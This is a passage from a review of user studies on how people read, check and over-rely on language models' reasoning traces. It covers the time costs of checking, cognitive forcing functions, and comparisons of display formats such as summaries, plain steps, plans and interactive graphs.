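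*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compared five displays, from a bare baseline to structured information about a model with a written narrative. Accuracy did not differ significantly between displays (35.8% to 41.7%), but average confidence rose from 3.33 with the baseline to 3.92 with the fullest display. Confidence in wrong predictions also rose, from 3.46 to 3.90. The narrative had no significant effect on accuracy or confidence beyond that of the information it described, so the gain in confidence may come from seeing more information of any kind rather than from prose.

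### What a raw trace adds

Almost nobody has observed people reading raw reasoning traces as closely as Inglis and Alcock observed mathematicians reading proofs. There seems to be no published eye-tracking study of people reading traces. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) uses eye-tracking to record how people read language models' responses, but apparently not their reasoning traces.

The nearest substitutes are small studies of software for displaying traces. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 18 people read one trace as plain text and two others in visual layouts. One participant compared the plain text to "a book without chapters". With the plain text, participants' summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1 out of 2, meaning partly right.

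The problems were easy. One asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer is 72, and about 65% of the steps in the model's trace were spent verifying or refining its work. Another problem asked how many years passed between the end of a truce in 1410 and a treaty in 1422, and 88% of the steps were spent this way.

So much repetition gives readers work that a proof does not. In a physics trace that Levy and colleagues reproduce, the model calculates 4.33, double-checks, and gets 4.33 "as before". A reader has to follow the second calculation to know whether it matches the first. If it does, they have learned little, because a model can repeat its own mistake.

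Backtracking strains working memory even more. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a 97-step trace of an arithmetic problem in which the model needs to borrow from the thousands digit but does not reduce it. This produces impossible results, such as a single digit equal to 10, and the model keeps going back to adjust earlier digits. Some of these corrections succeed. After each change, the reader has to remember the new digits and discard the old ones.

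The same study examined a trace about the 1977 New York Yankees baseball team, in which the model first gives a player's statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". In later steps, the model treats the same figures as established, although it has found no new evidence. Kintsch's account suggests that a reader will remember the figures and forget the doubt, and such a reader will not notice the change. The model also collects facts about another player, Roy White, but drops him without making the comparison that the facts were for.

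None of the six proofs in the 2012 experiment contains anything like this. An author presents every line of a proof as true, so a reader who finds a false line that the argument needs can reject the proof. In a trace, the model may correct a false line twenty steps later or never use it, so a reader who finds one also has to work out whether the answer still depends on it.

For *When the Chain Breaks*, nine experienced users of reasoning models examined a faulty reasoning trace, and four of them reported trouble connecting premises to conclusions. One user judged the initial plan, another looked at the key assumptions and results, and another searched the repetitive passages for errors. In a separate part of the study, the researchers encouraged 16 people to think aloud as they examined traces, but these people used software that marked suspected errors, so we can learn little about unaided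 reading from their comments. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers rated raw traces as harder to understand than summaries of them.

Studies that count the errors people find have mostly avoided these complications. Lim and colleagues showed participants solutions that averaged fewer than four steps, whereas traces in DeltaBench, a collection for studying errors in long reasoning, often have more than 100. Someone's success at checking a four-step solution is therefore a poor guide to how well they will check a raw trace.

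*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) automatically measures length, repetition and backtracking in reasoning traces, on the grounds that they make traces harder to follow. A language model counts the backtracking, but these counts don't measure how much each reversal hinders a human reader. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same solution with a planted error, adding an abandoned attempt to one group's copy, and comparing how many people in each group find the error.

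## What checking costs and when readers will pay it

Reading a trace once takes up a good deal of the time needed to check it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people read between 175 and 300 words a minute, but older adults and people reading in a second language are slower.

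The models in Young's study of hints typically wrote traces of more than 4,000 tokens. That is roughly 3,000 words, or nearly 13 minutes of reading. A trace of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, takes 31.5 minutes to read at the average speed, 25 for a fast reader and 43 for a slow one. These times cover one full reading, with no checking.

### A time budget for one trace

People probably read more slowly when they are looking for mistakes. In some of the speed tests in Brysbaert's review, readers have to mark the one word that spoils the sense of a short paragraph. In one paragraph, someone goes into town to buy shoes, then forgets to go to the flower shop to get them. Students read easy paragraphs of this kind at about 309 words a minute, and college-level ones at 212 in one test and between 130 and 154 in another. At 130 words a minute, the 7,500-word trace takes 58 minutes.

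The harder text accounts for some of that difference. But students taking these tests knew that every paragraph contained one mistake and roughly where it would be, while someone checking a trace doesn't know whether it contains a mistake or where to look.

A reader who finds a doubtful step also has to do something about it, so a full estimate has four parts:

time = (words ÷ reading speed) + (steps redone × time per step) + (facts looked up × time per fact) + (looks back × time per look)

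For a 7,500-word trace with 100 steps, a fairly light check might come to this:

| Part of the check | Assumption | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading once | 7,500 words at 238 a minute | 31.5 |
| Redoing steps | 20 steps at 30 seconds each | 10.0 |
| Looking up facts | 10 facts at 1 minute each | 10.0 |
| Looking back | 40 times at 10 seconds each | 6.7 |
| Total | | 58.2 |

The reading speed comes from a large body of research, and the figure of one minute per fact has some support. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened one of the sources provided and 1.08 minutes when they did not. The other figures are guesses, which an organisation can replace by timing a few of its own readers.

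An hour spent this way still leaves most of the steps unchecked. If the trace has one faulty step and the reader picks 20 of the 100 steps at random, the chance of picking the faulty one is only one in five. A reader who can tell which steps look doubtful will do better. Redoing all 100 steps would bring the total time to 98 minutes.

Whether an hour is too long to spend checking an explanation depends on how long the task would take without it. A reader can work out the area of a bathroom floor covered by 200 tiles, each a quarter of a square foot, in a few seconds, so it makes little sense to study a long reasoning trace for the answer. An hour is a short time to spend checking a task that would take an expert a week.

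### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, often without being aware of it. A person given an answer can do the task alone, verify the answer, or accept it, which takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. People choose whichever option seems most worthwhile, so in their account overreliance is a choice that depends on effort and rewards rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking.

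The account can be written as an inequality. Let *B* be the value a reader places on ending up with the right answer, and *C* the cost of verifying, in the same units. Let *p* be the reader's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and *q* the chance of ending up with the right answer after verifying. Accepting is worth *pB* and verifying is worth *qB* − *C*, so a reader will prefer verifying when

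(*q* − *p*) × *B* > *C*

Verifying must also beat doing the task alone, which has its own cost and its own chance of success.

Suppose a reader thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, expects to be right 95% of the time after checking for an hour, and values that hour at £30. Checking raises the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than £200. If the AI improves until the reader thinks it is right 94% of the time, and checking still leads to 95%, a right answer must be worth more than £3,000 to justify the check. Readers therefore have less reason to check a better AI, although each remaining mistake may do as much harm as before.

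*B* is also the value to the reader, which may differ from the value to the employer. A clerk who is paid the same whether the answer is right or wrong may see little reason to spend the hour checking, however much a mistake would cost the company.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The first three studies shared some participants, so the participant numbers in the table add up to more than 731.

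| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | The size of the maze, and whether people saw a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, with no detectable effect in the other two sizes |
| 2 | 340 | A highlighted path or written directions | People overrelied less with the highlighted path, in both medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | How plainly the display showed that the path crossed a wall | Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
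| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | People overrelied less with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | The reward people would give up to get an explanation | People gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions |

The first study supports the idea that an explanation helps when it saves a lot of work. Anyone can solve a small maze at a glance, so a highlighted path saves almost no work. In a maze of 2,500 squares, following the path and watching for walls is far easier than searching for the exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected an improvement in the medium mazes but did not find one, so the saving may have to be large before it changes what people do.

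The reward for checking can be small. With the fourth study's bonuses, if the AI were wrong on one maze in five, a perfect check would raise the expected bonus by a fifth of a cent at the lower rate and by 10 cents at the higher rate. Many experiments on overreliance pay a flat fee, so their participants may accept more wrong answers than people with something at stake would.

The second study is the most relevant to anyone who plans to show people reasoning traces. The written directions were lists such as "left, up, right", next to the maze. People who saw them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. The directions contained everything a reader needed to catch the mistake, but using them took too much effort. Matching each word to a square is almost as much work as solving the maze, and it adds extraneous load, like the separate diagram in the geometry example.

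Written reasoning may still help in other tasks, since a list of directions is an unusually awkward text and many arguments are easier to follow in words. The highlighted paths were also unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible break in the wall, but a faulty trace may not contain such an obvious sign of error. Only 15 people saw the path that turned blue, too few to establish that overreliance would disappear.

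### When an explanation persuades

Other researchers think the mere presence of an explanation persuades people, who take it as a sign of competence and do not examine the reasons it gives.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* supports this view. Its 308 participants each answered eight two-choice trivia questions that most people get wrong, with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Explanations made participants agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

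The effort of checking can explain why these explanations failed to reduce overreliance. If an explanation cites population figures, a reader who doesn't know the figures still has to look them up, so checking takes no less effort than before. But this doesn't explain why agreement rose instead of staying the same.

Another result fits better with the idea that readers check more when checking takes less effort. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader can see that 213 is about half of 430 without looking anything up. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. However,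 the researchers had not planned the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Some answers came with links to sources, which were mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, even though doing so took little effort. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Opening a source seems to have helped, although the people who did so may have been more careful to begin with.

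Explanations raised average accuracy in this experiment. Without sources, they raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. At those rates, adding explanations would improve average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 30% of the time. An organisation that looks only at the average could see an improvement and miss that its readers are catching fewer mistakes.

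Explanations can also distract readers from things they know and the AI does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw a model's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final.

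In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the model had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the model did not have this rating. With it, the participants could outperform the model, so they had good reason to overrule the model more often.

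People did depart from the model's answer, but less often when they could see its reasoning. In the second half, their final decisions agreed with the model 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a short version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The extra rating, which only they had, improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. "Crowds out" is therefore a strong description, since people who saw the reasoning still kept more than four-fifths of the rating's benefit. Some of the difference may also reflect a higher starting point, because seeing the reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half.

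Persuasion seems to explain this experiment better than the effort of checking does. Participants had already decided before they saw the recommendation, so accepting it saved them little work. The reasoning also could not help them judge how much personality fit should matter, because the model had no information about it.

Participants may not have read much of the reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang displayed it word by word so that people would read it, but at 20 words a second, or 1,200 a minute. That is five times the average reading speed, and according to a review that Brysbaert cites, nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Unless participants went back over the text once it was complete, many of them were responding to the sight of reasoning rather than its content. This might also explain why the long version had no more effect on agreement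 than the short one, unlike the longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

All the readers in *Quality Without Usefulness*, including those who compared the five displays, were language models standing in for people, so it does not directly test whether content matters to human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one experiment, some saw a narrative written for a different week. Their average confidence was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for those with the correct narrative and 3.81 for those with none. Accuracy was about the same in all three conditions.

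In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts. The model judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no narrative but only 15% when they saw one, because the narratives made the corrupted data seem sensible. This is a reason for caution about using models as checkers, but it is only indirect evidence about people, who get tired and bored and have other things to do.

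The same inequality can account for both persuasion and effort. An explanation can encourage checking by making mistakes easier to see, which lowers *C*, the effort of verifying. It can also discourage checking by making the AI seem competent, which raises *p*, the reader's estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. Many explanations probably do both, and the balance depends on the task. The highlighted path in a large maze mainly reduced the effort, while Theta's explanations mainly raised trust, except when a contradiction revealed the mistake.

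This may also explain why written directions did not increase overreliance in the mazes, whereas a purely persuasive explanation should have increased it. Participants in those studies first practised with the AI and found out after each maze whether it had been right, so they had some basis for estimating *p*. Theta's users and the hiring managers received no such feedback, so the look of the text may have influenced them more. Nobody has compared the two situations directly, but if this explanation is right, readers should see an AI fail a few times before they start checking its work.

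### Making readers engage

A designer can make an AI's answer harder to accept instead of making it easier to check. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people before they accept an answer, for example by making them answer first, wait, or fill in part of an explanation. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, forcing functions reduce uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do.

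Forcing functions can also make people reject good answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they reduced reliance on an AI's correct predictions as well as its incorrect ones, so overall performance did not improve. Participants performed best with the designs they least liked and trusted.

When an AI is usually right, a small drop in how often readers accept its right answers can cancel a large rise in how often they correct its wrong ones. Suppose it gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a reader who overrules a right answer replaces it with a wrong one. If readers accept one percentage point fewer of the right answers, they lose 0.9 of an answer on average, and they must correct nine percentage points more of the wrong ones to make up for it. The exchange may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right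 one, but judging that requires counting both kinds of error.

**Answering first** takes as much work as doing the task. For a short problem like the bathroom floor, that is manageable, and the reader can then compare the two answers without studying the trace. For a task that would take a week, it defeats the purpose of using an AI. Chen, Gao and Liang found that reasoning swayed people who had already answered, so answering first does not remove the effect of persuasion. It may have reduced the effect, but their experiment cannot show whether it did, because it had no comparison group that skipped the first decision.

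**Delays** are easier to add. One version makes people wait for the AI's suggestion, in the hope that they will think about the problem first. Chen, Gao and Liang disabled the decision buttons for five seconds at each stage to prevent rushed judgments. Five seconds may stop someone from clicking by reflex, but it is only long enough to read about 20 words. A delay long enough to read a 7,500-word trace would last half an hour, and the reader could still do something else during it.

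**Partial explanations** leave some of the reasoning for the reader to supply. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested them in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network with links of different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People with partial explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people with none, but people with full explanations accepted fewer still.

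That result counts against withholding information for its own sake. A full explanation of a route lets the reader add up the lengths and compare them, just as a highlighted path lets someone look for walls. If part of the explanation is missing, the reader has to work harder, but spends some of that effort reconstructing the explanation rather than checking it. Partial explanations may be more useful when a full one is too long to read, but neither study tested this.

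**Questions about the reasoning** can direct the reader's effort to a particular part of it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

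The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing cognitive load. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so asking users which design they prefer would have led to the wrong choice. Combining the two exercises brought no clear benefit and may have done harm.

The finding may not apply to a long calculation, because a plan is much shorter than a raw trace and a piece of writing has no single right answer. But asking what a solution assumes takes little effort for what it covers. To answer, the reader has to return to the original problem, where it is easy to see that a model misread 20 tiles as 24. Redoing the steps would not reveal that mistake.

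*AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing function designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed most clearly among people low in *need for cognition*, the tendency to enjoy demanding thinking. In the studies of partial explanations, people high in this trait also gained more from the AI's explanations.

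The evidence doesn't yet support choosing checkers by testing their need for cognition, though. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected this trait to change how much explanations helped in the largest mazes, but found no sign that it did. In a study of loan decisions, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people high and low in the trait.

Repetition may be a bigger problem than personality. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some research has found that forcing functions make people more likely to accept a machine's suggestions uncritically, and physicians can see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them, which is called "alert fatigue". Someone who has to list the assumptions behind every trace may soon learn to type whatever lets them move on. An experiment with one short session is unlikely to reveal this, so a team that adds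 such a question should keep reading the answers.

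## Choosing the form in which to show the reasoning

A team that sets up a checking task can often change how it displays the solutions, even though it cannot make the problems easier. Even if a company provides only summaries of its model's reasoning, the team can ask the model to write out a solution in numbered steps, or use software to draw it as a diagram.

Each form is meant to spare the reader some kind of load. The table shows how the correct bathroom solution might look in each.

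| Form | The bathroom solution in this form | Load the form is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | "50 square feet" | All the load of reading, although anyone who wants to check has to solve the problem |
| Full trace | Every calculation, including the abandoned attempt in square inches | The effort of guessing at steps the model left out |
| Summary | "I converted the tiles to feet, found both sides and multiplied" | Extraneous load from length, repetition and backtracking |
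| Plain numbered steps | Five short steps in order | Extraneous load from working out where each step begins and ends |
| Plan first | "Convert to feet, find each side, multiply", followed by the calculations | Extraneous load from working out what each step is for |
| Subproblems first | "How wide is the floor? How long is it? What is its area?", each answered in turn | Intrinsic load, because the reader handles fewer elements at a time |
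| Self-contained steps | A last step that repeats the width (5 feet) and the length (10 feet) before multiplying them | Extraneous load from remembering earlier results or looking back for them |
| Interactive or graphical display | Boxes for the width and the length, with arrows to a box for the area | Extraneous load from searching for the source of each number |

A form of explanation can remove one demand on the reader but add another, usually by using more words. Only experiments with readers can show which effect is larger.

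### Answer, summary or full trace

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on how much reasoning to show. The 559 participants answered ten logic questions like those in the American law school admission test. For one, they had to choose which of five statements most closely parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. An AI chat window appeared beside each question, and participants had to consult it at least once before answering.

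One group saw only the model's answer. Another saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. A third saw a summary of the reasoning and the answer. The researchers had predicted that both the full trace and the summary would improve people's scores, but neither did. People answered an average of 6.18 questions correctly with the answer only, 6.11 with summaries and 5.46 with full traces.

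The researchers chose questions on which the models scored five out of ten, so anyone who always copied the AI could expect to score about 5. People who saw only the answer beat that by 1.18 questions, people who saw summaries by 1.11, and people who saw full traces by only 0.46. The full-trace group therefore added much less of their own judgment to the AI's output.

None of the groups knew how well they had done. People who saw only the answer estimated that they had answered 7.92 questions correctly on average, compared with 7.91 for those who saw full traces and 8.07 for those who saw summaries. People who saw either form of reasoning trusted the AI more and found the experience more interesting.

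The summary and the answer alone are fairly easy to compare because both came from GPT-5. The comparison suggests that a summary can raise trust without helping people answer correctly. The poor result for full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used traces from another model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored equally well on these questions, but one may have written more clearly or made more convincing mistakes.

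The button that revealed the answer is another difference between the groups. Fernandes and colleagues argue that, if anything, it should have helped by giving people a chance to think before they saw the answer. But anyone who didn't press it had to work out the model's answer from the trace. A better test would use one model throughout and compare its full traces with summaries of them, as the researchers suggest.

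Fernandes and colleagues also see their result as evidence against the cost-benefit account of overreliance from the maze experiments. They take that account to predict that people rely less on an AI when its explanations take effort to read. But the account predicts that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. A long trace hardly does that, so its failure to help is roughly what the account predicts.

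In their comments, 35.3% of the full-trace group described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Only 20.8% of the full-trace group and 28.6% of the summary group described forming their own answer and comparing it with the model's. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one person asked the model to "dumb it down".

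A bad explanation can do harm even when the answer is right, which is another argument for showing only the answer. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people identified the architectural styles of buildings. Some received correct AI advice with an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations reduced their performance during the task, and they also did worse later, when they identified buildings without the AI. This matters for organisations that use AI explanations to train new staff, although the explanations in the study were about images and were not reasoning traces.

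Showing the reasoning seems more useful when it contains information the user cannot get elsewhere. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display on the Effective Use of LLM-based Analytics*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025) tested this with 84 people who used an AI assistant to analyse data. Displaying the reasoning improved *representational fidelity*, roughly how accurate a picture users get of what the system represents. The results also suggested that it indirectly improved how well people did the task.

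The difference between the tasks may explain why these results are more encouraging than those for the logic questions. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a user who sees a sales total may need the reasoning to find out whether the assistant subtracted returned goods.

### Plans, subproblems and self-contained steps

Lim and colleagues found that breaking a solution into parts can make errors harder to find. Their six formats were a direct answer, plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, subproblems solved in order (Least-to-Most), several sampled solutions with a score for how far they agreed, and a solution based on a stored template for that type of problem.

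They report that readers located the error 95.5% of the time in plain steps, 90.5% with subproblems first, and 57.1% with a plan first. These percentages leave out readers who missed the error or could not say where it was. The table counts every faulty solution, which lowers the rates to 87.5%, 73.1%, and 50%.

| Format | Faulty solutions in which readers named the right step | Correct solutions that readers flagged as faulty or could not judge | Votes for most helpful format |
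|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Subproblems first | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Plan first | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Stored template | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |
| Several sampled solutions | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |

The remaining five of the 50 participants saw no difference between the formats.

Plain steps clearly did better than plans at helping readers locate errors. Their advantage over subproblems is less certain, because the counts are close and the material differed. The researchers planted errors in factual questions only in the subproblem and template formats, while those in plain steps and plans were all in mathematics and logic problems. The difference in false alarms between plain steps and subproblems is only three judgments.

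Lim and colleagues did not test why plans made errors harder to locate. One possible reason is that a plan mentions each operation before the model carries it out. If the plan is to multiply the number of tiles by their length and the calculation goes wrong, a reader could place the error in either the plan or the calculation. The wording may also matter, because the researchers used a different prompt for each format and the solutions differed in length and detail as well as structure.

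People's preferences did not match their performance. Of the 50 participants, 24 chose plans or subproblems as the most helpful format overall, and 11 chose plain steps. Participants did recognise some strengths of plain steps, which received the most votes for showing how the problem was solved (21) and for making errors easy to detect (16). But subproblems received the most votes for helping people evaluate a solution critically, even though readers of that format flagged the largest share of correct solutions as wrong.

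Schröppel tried to reduce the load on readers by making every step self-contained. Each step had a goal, the premises it relied on and a partial result. Readers could click a reference to highlight the earlier steps that the current one depended on. They could also write a correction at a faulty step, and the model would then redo the solution from that point.

The test gave no evidence that self-contained steps helped people find or correct mistakes. Each participant checked four solutions, two of them wrong. Of the 37 people with self-contained steps, 13 recognised a wrong answer at least once, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Among those who did, corrections led the model to the right answer for 36% of the wrong solutions with self-contained steps and 60% with ordinary text. The difference in successful corrections could be due to chance.

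Even so, participants rated the self-contained format higher for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43).

### Changing the display

Zhou and colleagues presented the same reasoning in different forms. The plain-text version was a sequence of paragraphs with calculations. One interactive version kept ordinary sentences but showed one step at a time. Another presented the solution as lines of simplified computer code, and a third as a graph, with boxes for quantities and arrows for the operations connecting them.

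All three interactive versions showed the problem on the left of the screen and the solution on the right. A short summary of the important quantities appeared below the problem, and each quantity had the same colour wherever it appeared. In the bathroom example, a reader could follow the 20 tiles from the question into the calculation of the length without searching for the number.

Readers identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text, 79.3% with interactive steps, 80.1% with code and 85.2% with the graph. Readers took about 65 seconds per solution with plain text and 58 to 60 seconds with the interactive versions. The differences in time could be due to chance, but the better accuracy apparently did not require more time.

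The three interactive versions did not differ reliably from one another, so the results do not establish that people should read reasoning as graphs. The graph had a 19.1-point advantage over plain text, and the interactive steps, which kept ordinary sentences, had a 13.2-point advantage. Perhaps two-thirds of the graph's benefit therefore came from features that the two versions shared.

The code version showed all its lines at once and did about as well as the interactive steps, so showing one step at a time may not be essential either. A simple page with the question beside the solution and the important quantities in colour might give much of the benefit. Zhou and colleagues did not test such a page, but it would follow the same principle of reducing searching as writing the steps of a geometry solution onto the diagram.

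A graph that works for a short solution may not work for a raw trace. Zhou and colleagues used solutions of four to seven steps. In an early study with four experts, Felder and colleagues showed full reasoning traces as a graph of boxes and links and in two other layouts. One expert liked the arrows, but the other three preferred the alternatives. The researchers concluded that a graph of a dense trace had too many crossing links and required too much searching.

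The two layouts with a clearer reading order were kept. One nests the parts of a reasoning trace in boxes from top to bottom, and the other puts them on a timeline from left to right. A separate language model divides the trace into phases, such as restating the problem or checking an answer, and summarises each one. Readers can open a phase to see the original text. All four experts in the early study started with the summaries and looked at the details selectively.

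In the main study, 18 people described the model's strategy more accurately, and with less perceived effort, when they used either layout instead of plain text. This is good evidence that an overview helps people follow a long trace, but finding a mistake is a different task from describing a strategy. A reader who trusts the summary of a phase may never open the text that contains the error, and the summarising model can also make errors.

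### Why plain steps win one comparison and lose another

Plain steps were the best format in Lim and colleagues' study and the worst in Zhou and colleagues' study, mainly because the two studies compared them with different alternatives. Lim and colleagues compared plain steps with solutions that had more structure in the text, such as a plan or a template, while Zhou and colleagues compared plain text with displays that made the same solution easier to follow. Lim and colleagues did not test an interactive display, and Zhou and colleagues did not test plans or templates, so plain wording may be better than planned wording, and an interactive display may improve both.

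Cognitive load theory suggests why the two kinds of structure could have opposite effects. A plan gives the reader more statements to relate to one another. Colour and a side panel add little to read and make it easier to find a number's source. Schröppel's format had clickable references, but its text was three times as long, which may be why its interactive features did not help in the same way.

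The tasks also differed. Zhou and colleagues used only school mathematics, with nine types of error, including missing steps and contradictions. Lim and colleagues used mathematics, logic and factual questions, but only two types of error, wrong calculations and false premises. A reader can point to a wrong calculation more easily than to a step that isn't there, which could help explain why readers of plain steps had such different success rates in the two studies.

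Each of Lim and colleagues' participants saw the same problem in all six formats, in random order, with errors in only some of them. By the second or third version, a reader could have learned the right answer and spotted a version that differed from it. Zhou and colleagues gave people a new problem each time. The difference between 95.5% and 66.1% therefore doesn't show that one study's plain steps were clearer. Each study is better evidence about the formats it compared directly, although the high share of faulty solutions in Zhou and colleagues' study makes its accuracy scores harder to interpret.

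An organisation could test whether plain numbered steps work better beside the question, with matching colours, by showing them that way to one group of readers and on an ordinary page to another. Each reader should see each problem only once, and about half the solutions should be correct.

### When to show the reasoning and how certain it should sound

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters when people see an AI's reasoning. In the experiment, 68 people judged an AI's answers to factual questions. One group saw the reasoning at once, another after a short delay, and another only if they clicked a button. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, and neither acceptance nor trust differed significantly between groups. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

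The tone of the reasoning mattered more. The researchers added a sentence to some explanations saying that the model was confident, and to others saying that it was unsure. People accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with the unsure one. The 12-point difference in acceptance between the confident and unsure versions was larger than the eight-point difference between correct reasoning (94%) and reasoning with a planted flaw (86%).

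Accepting fewer answers did not necessarily mean judging them better. In the study's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it is not on the West Coast. Accepting that answer is the right decision despite the bad argument. If the other questions worked the same way, the sentence expressing uncertainty mostly led people to reject correct answers.

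A statement of confidence is useful only if the model is more often right when it sounds confident. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the probabilities the model had assigned to them. A team that has not tested whether its own model is more often right when it sounds confident would do better to remove such statements from the reasoning.

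Some of Sun and colleagues' participants commented that they wanted a summary first, with the full version available on request. *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025) offers some support for giving users this kind of control. In its experiment with 96 people, explanations that users opened themselves produced less extraneous cognitive load than explanations that appeared automatically. Lower load was associated with greater trust and better performance in data analysis.

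When reasoning is optional, many people may not open it, just as most users of the fictional AI Theta never opened a source. Optional reasoning is fine for someone who wants occasional help with data, but a reviewer whose approval depends on a particular step should see that step without having to ask.

### Better ratings or better checking?

People often rate a display highly even when it doesn't help them, so the table lists how well they performed separately from how they rated the display.

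| Study and form | Performance | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues: summary, compared with answer only | No detectable difference in correct answers | More trust and interest |
| Fernandes and colleagues: full trace, compared with answer only | 0.72 fewer correct answers out of ten | More trust and interest |
| Lim and colleagues: plan first, compared with plain steps | Fewer errors located | Slightly more votes for most helpful format |
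| Schröppel: self-contained steps, compared with ordinary text | No detectable difference in accuracy | Easier to use and more useful |
| Zhou and colleagues: interactive graph, compared with plain text | More errors located | Better for understanding and more satisfying |
| Felder and colleagues: two visual layouts, compared with plain text | More accurate descriptions of the model's strategy | Less perceived effort |

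Readers rated the new form higher in every row, but it improved their performance in only two. A pilot that asks staff which display they prefer would therefore probably favour a new display, even if it made their checking worse. Ratings are still useful for finding practical problems, such as text that people cannot read or buttons they do not understand, and how much people like a tool affects whether they keep using it. But a team should choose between forms by counting the errors that readers catch and the correct solutions they wrongly reject.

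### Matching the form to the purpose

If a reader can check the answer independently faster than they can read the reasoning, showing only the answer is the best starting point. This is much less useful when the reader has to correct the work, because the answer alone doesn't show where the mistake is.

When readers need to find a faulty step in a short solution, the evidence favours plain numbered steps, with the question beside them and the important quantities marked. A graph is worth trying when the solution consists mainly of quantities that depend on one another. It is probably less suitable for a legal argument, where the hard part is often working out what a sentence means.

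Most people need an overview to follow a long raw trace. Dividing the trace into chronological phases, each with a summary that opens to show the original text, suits readers who want to know what the model tried and why it changed course. Readers who also have to approve the result should check a complete written solution too, because an error may be in a phase they did not open.

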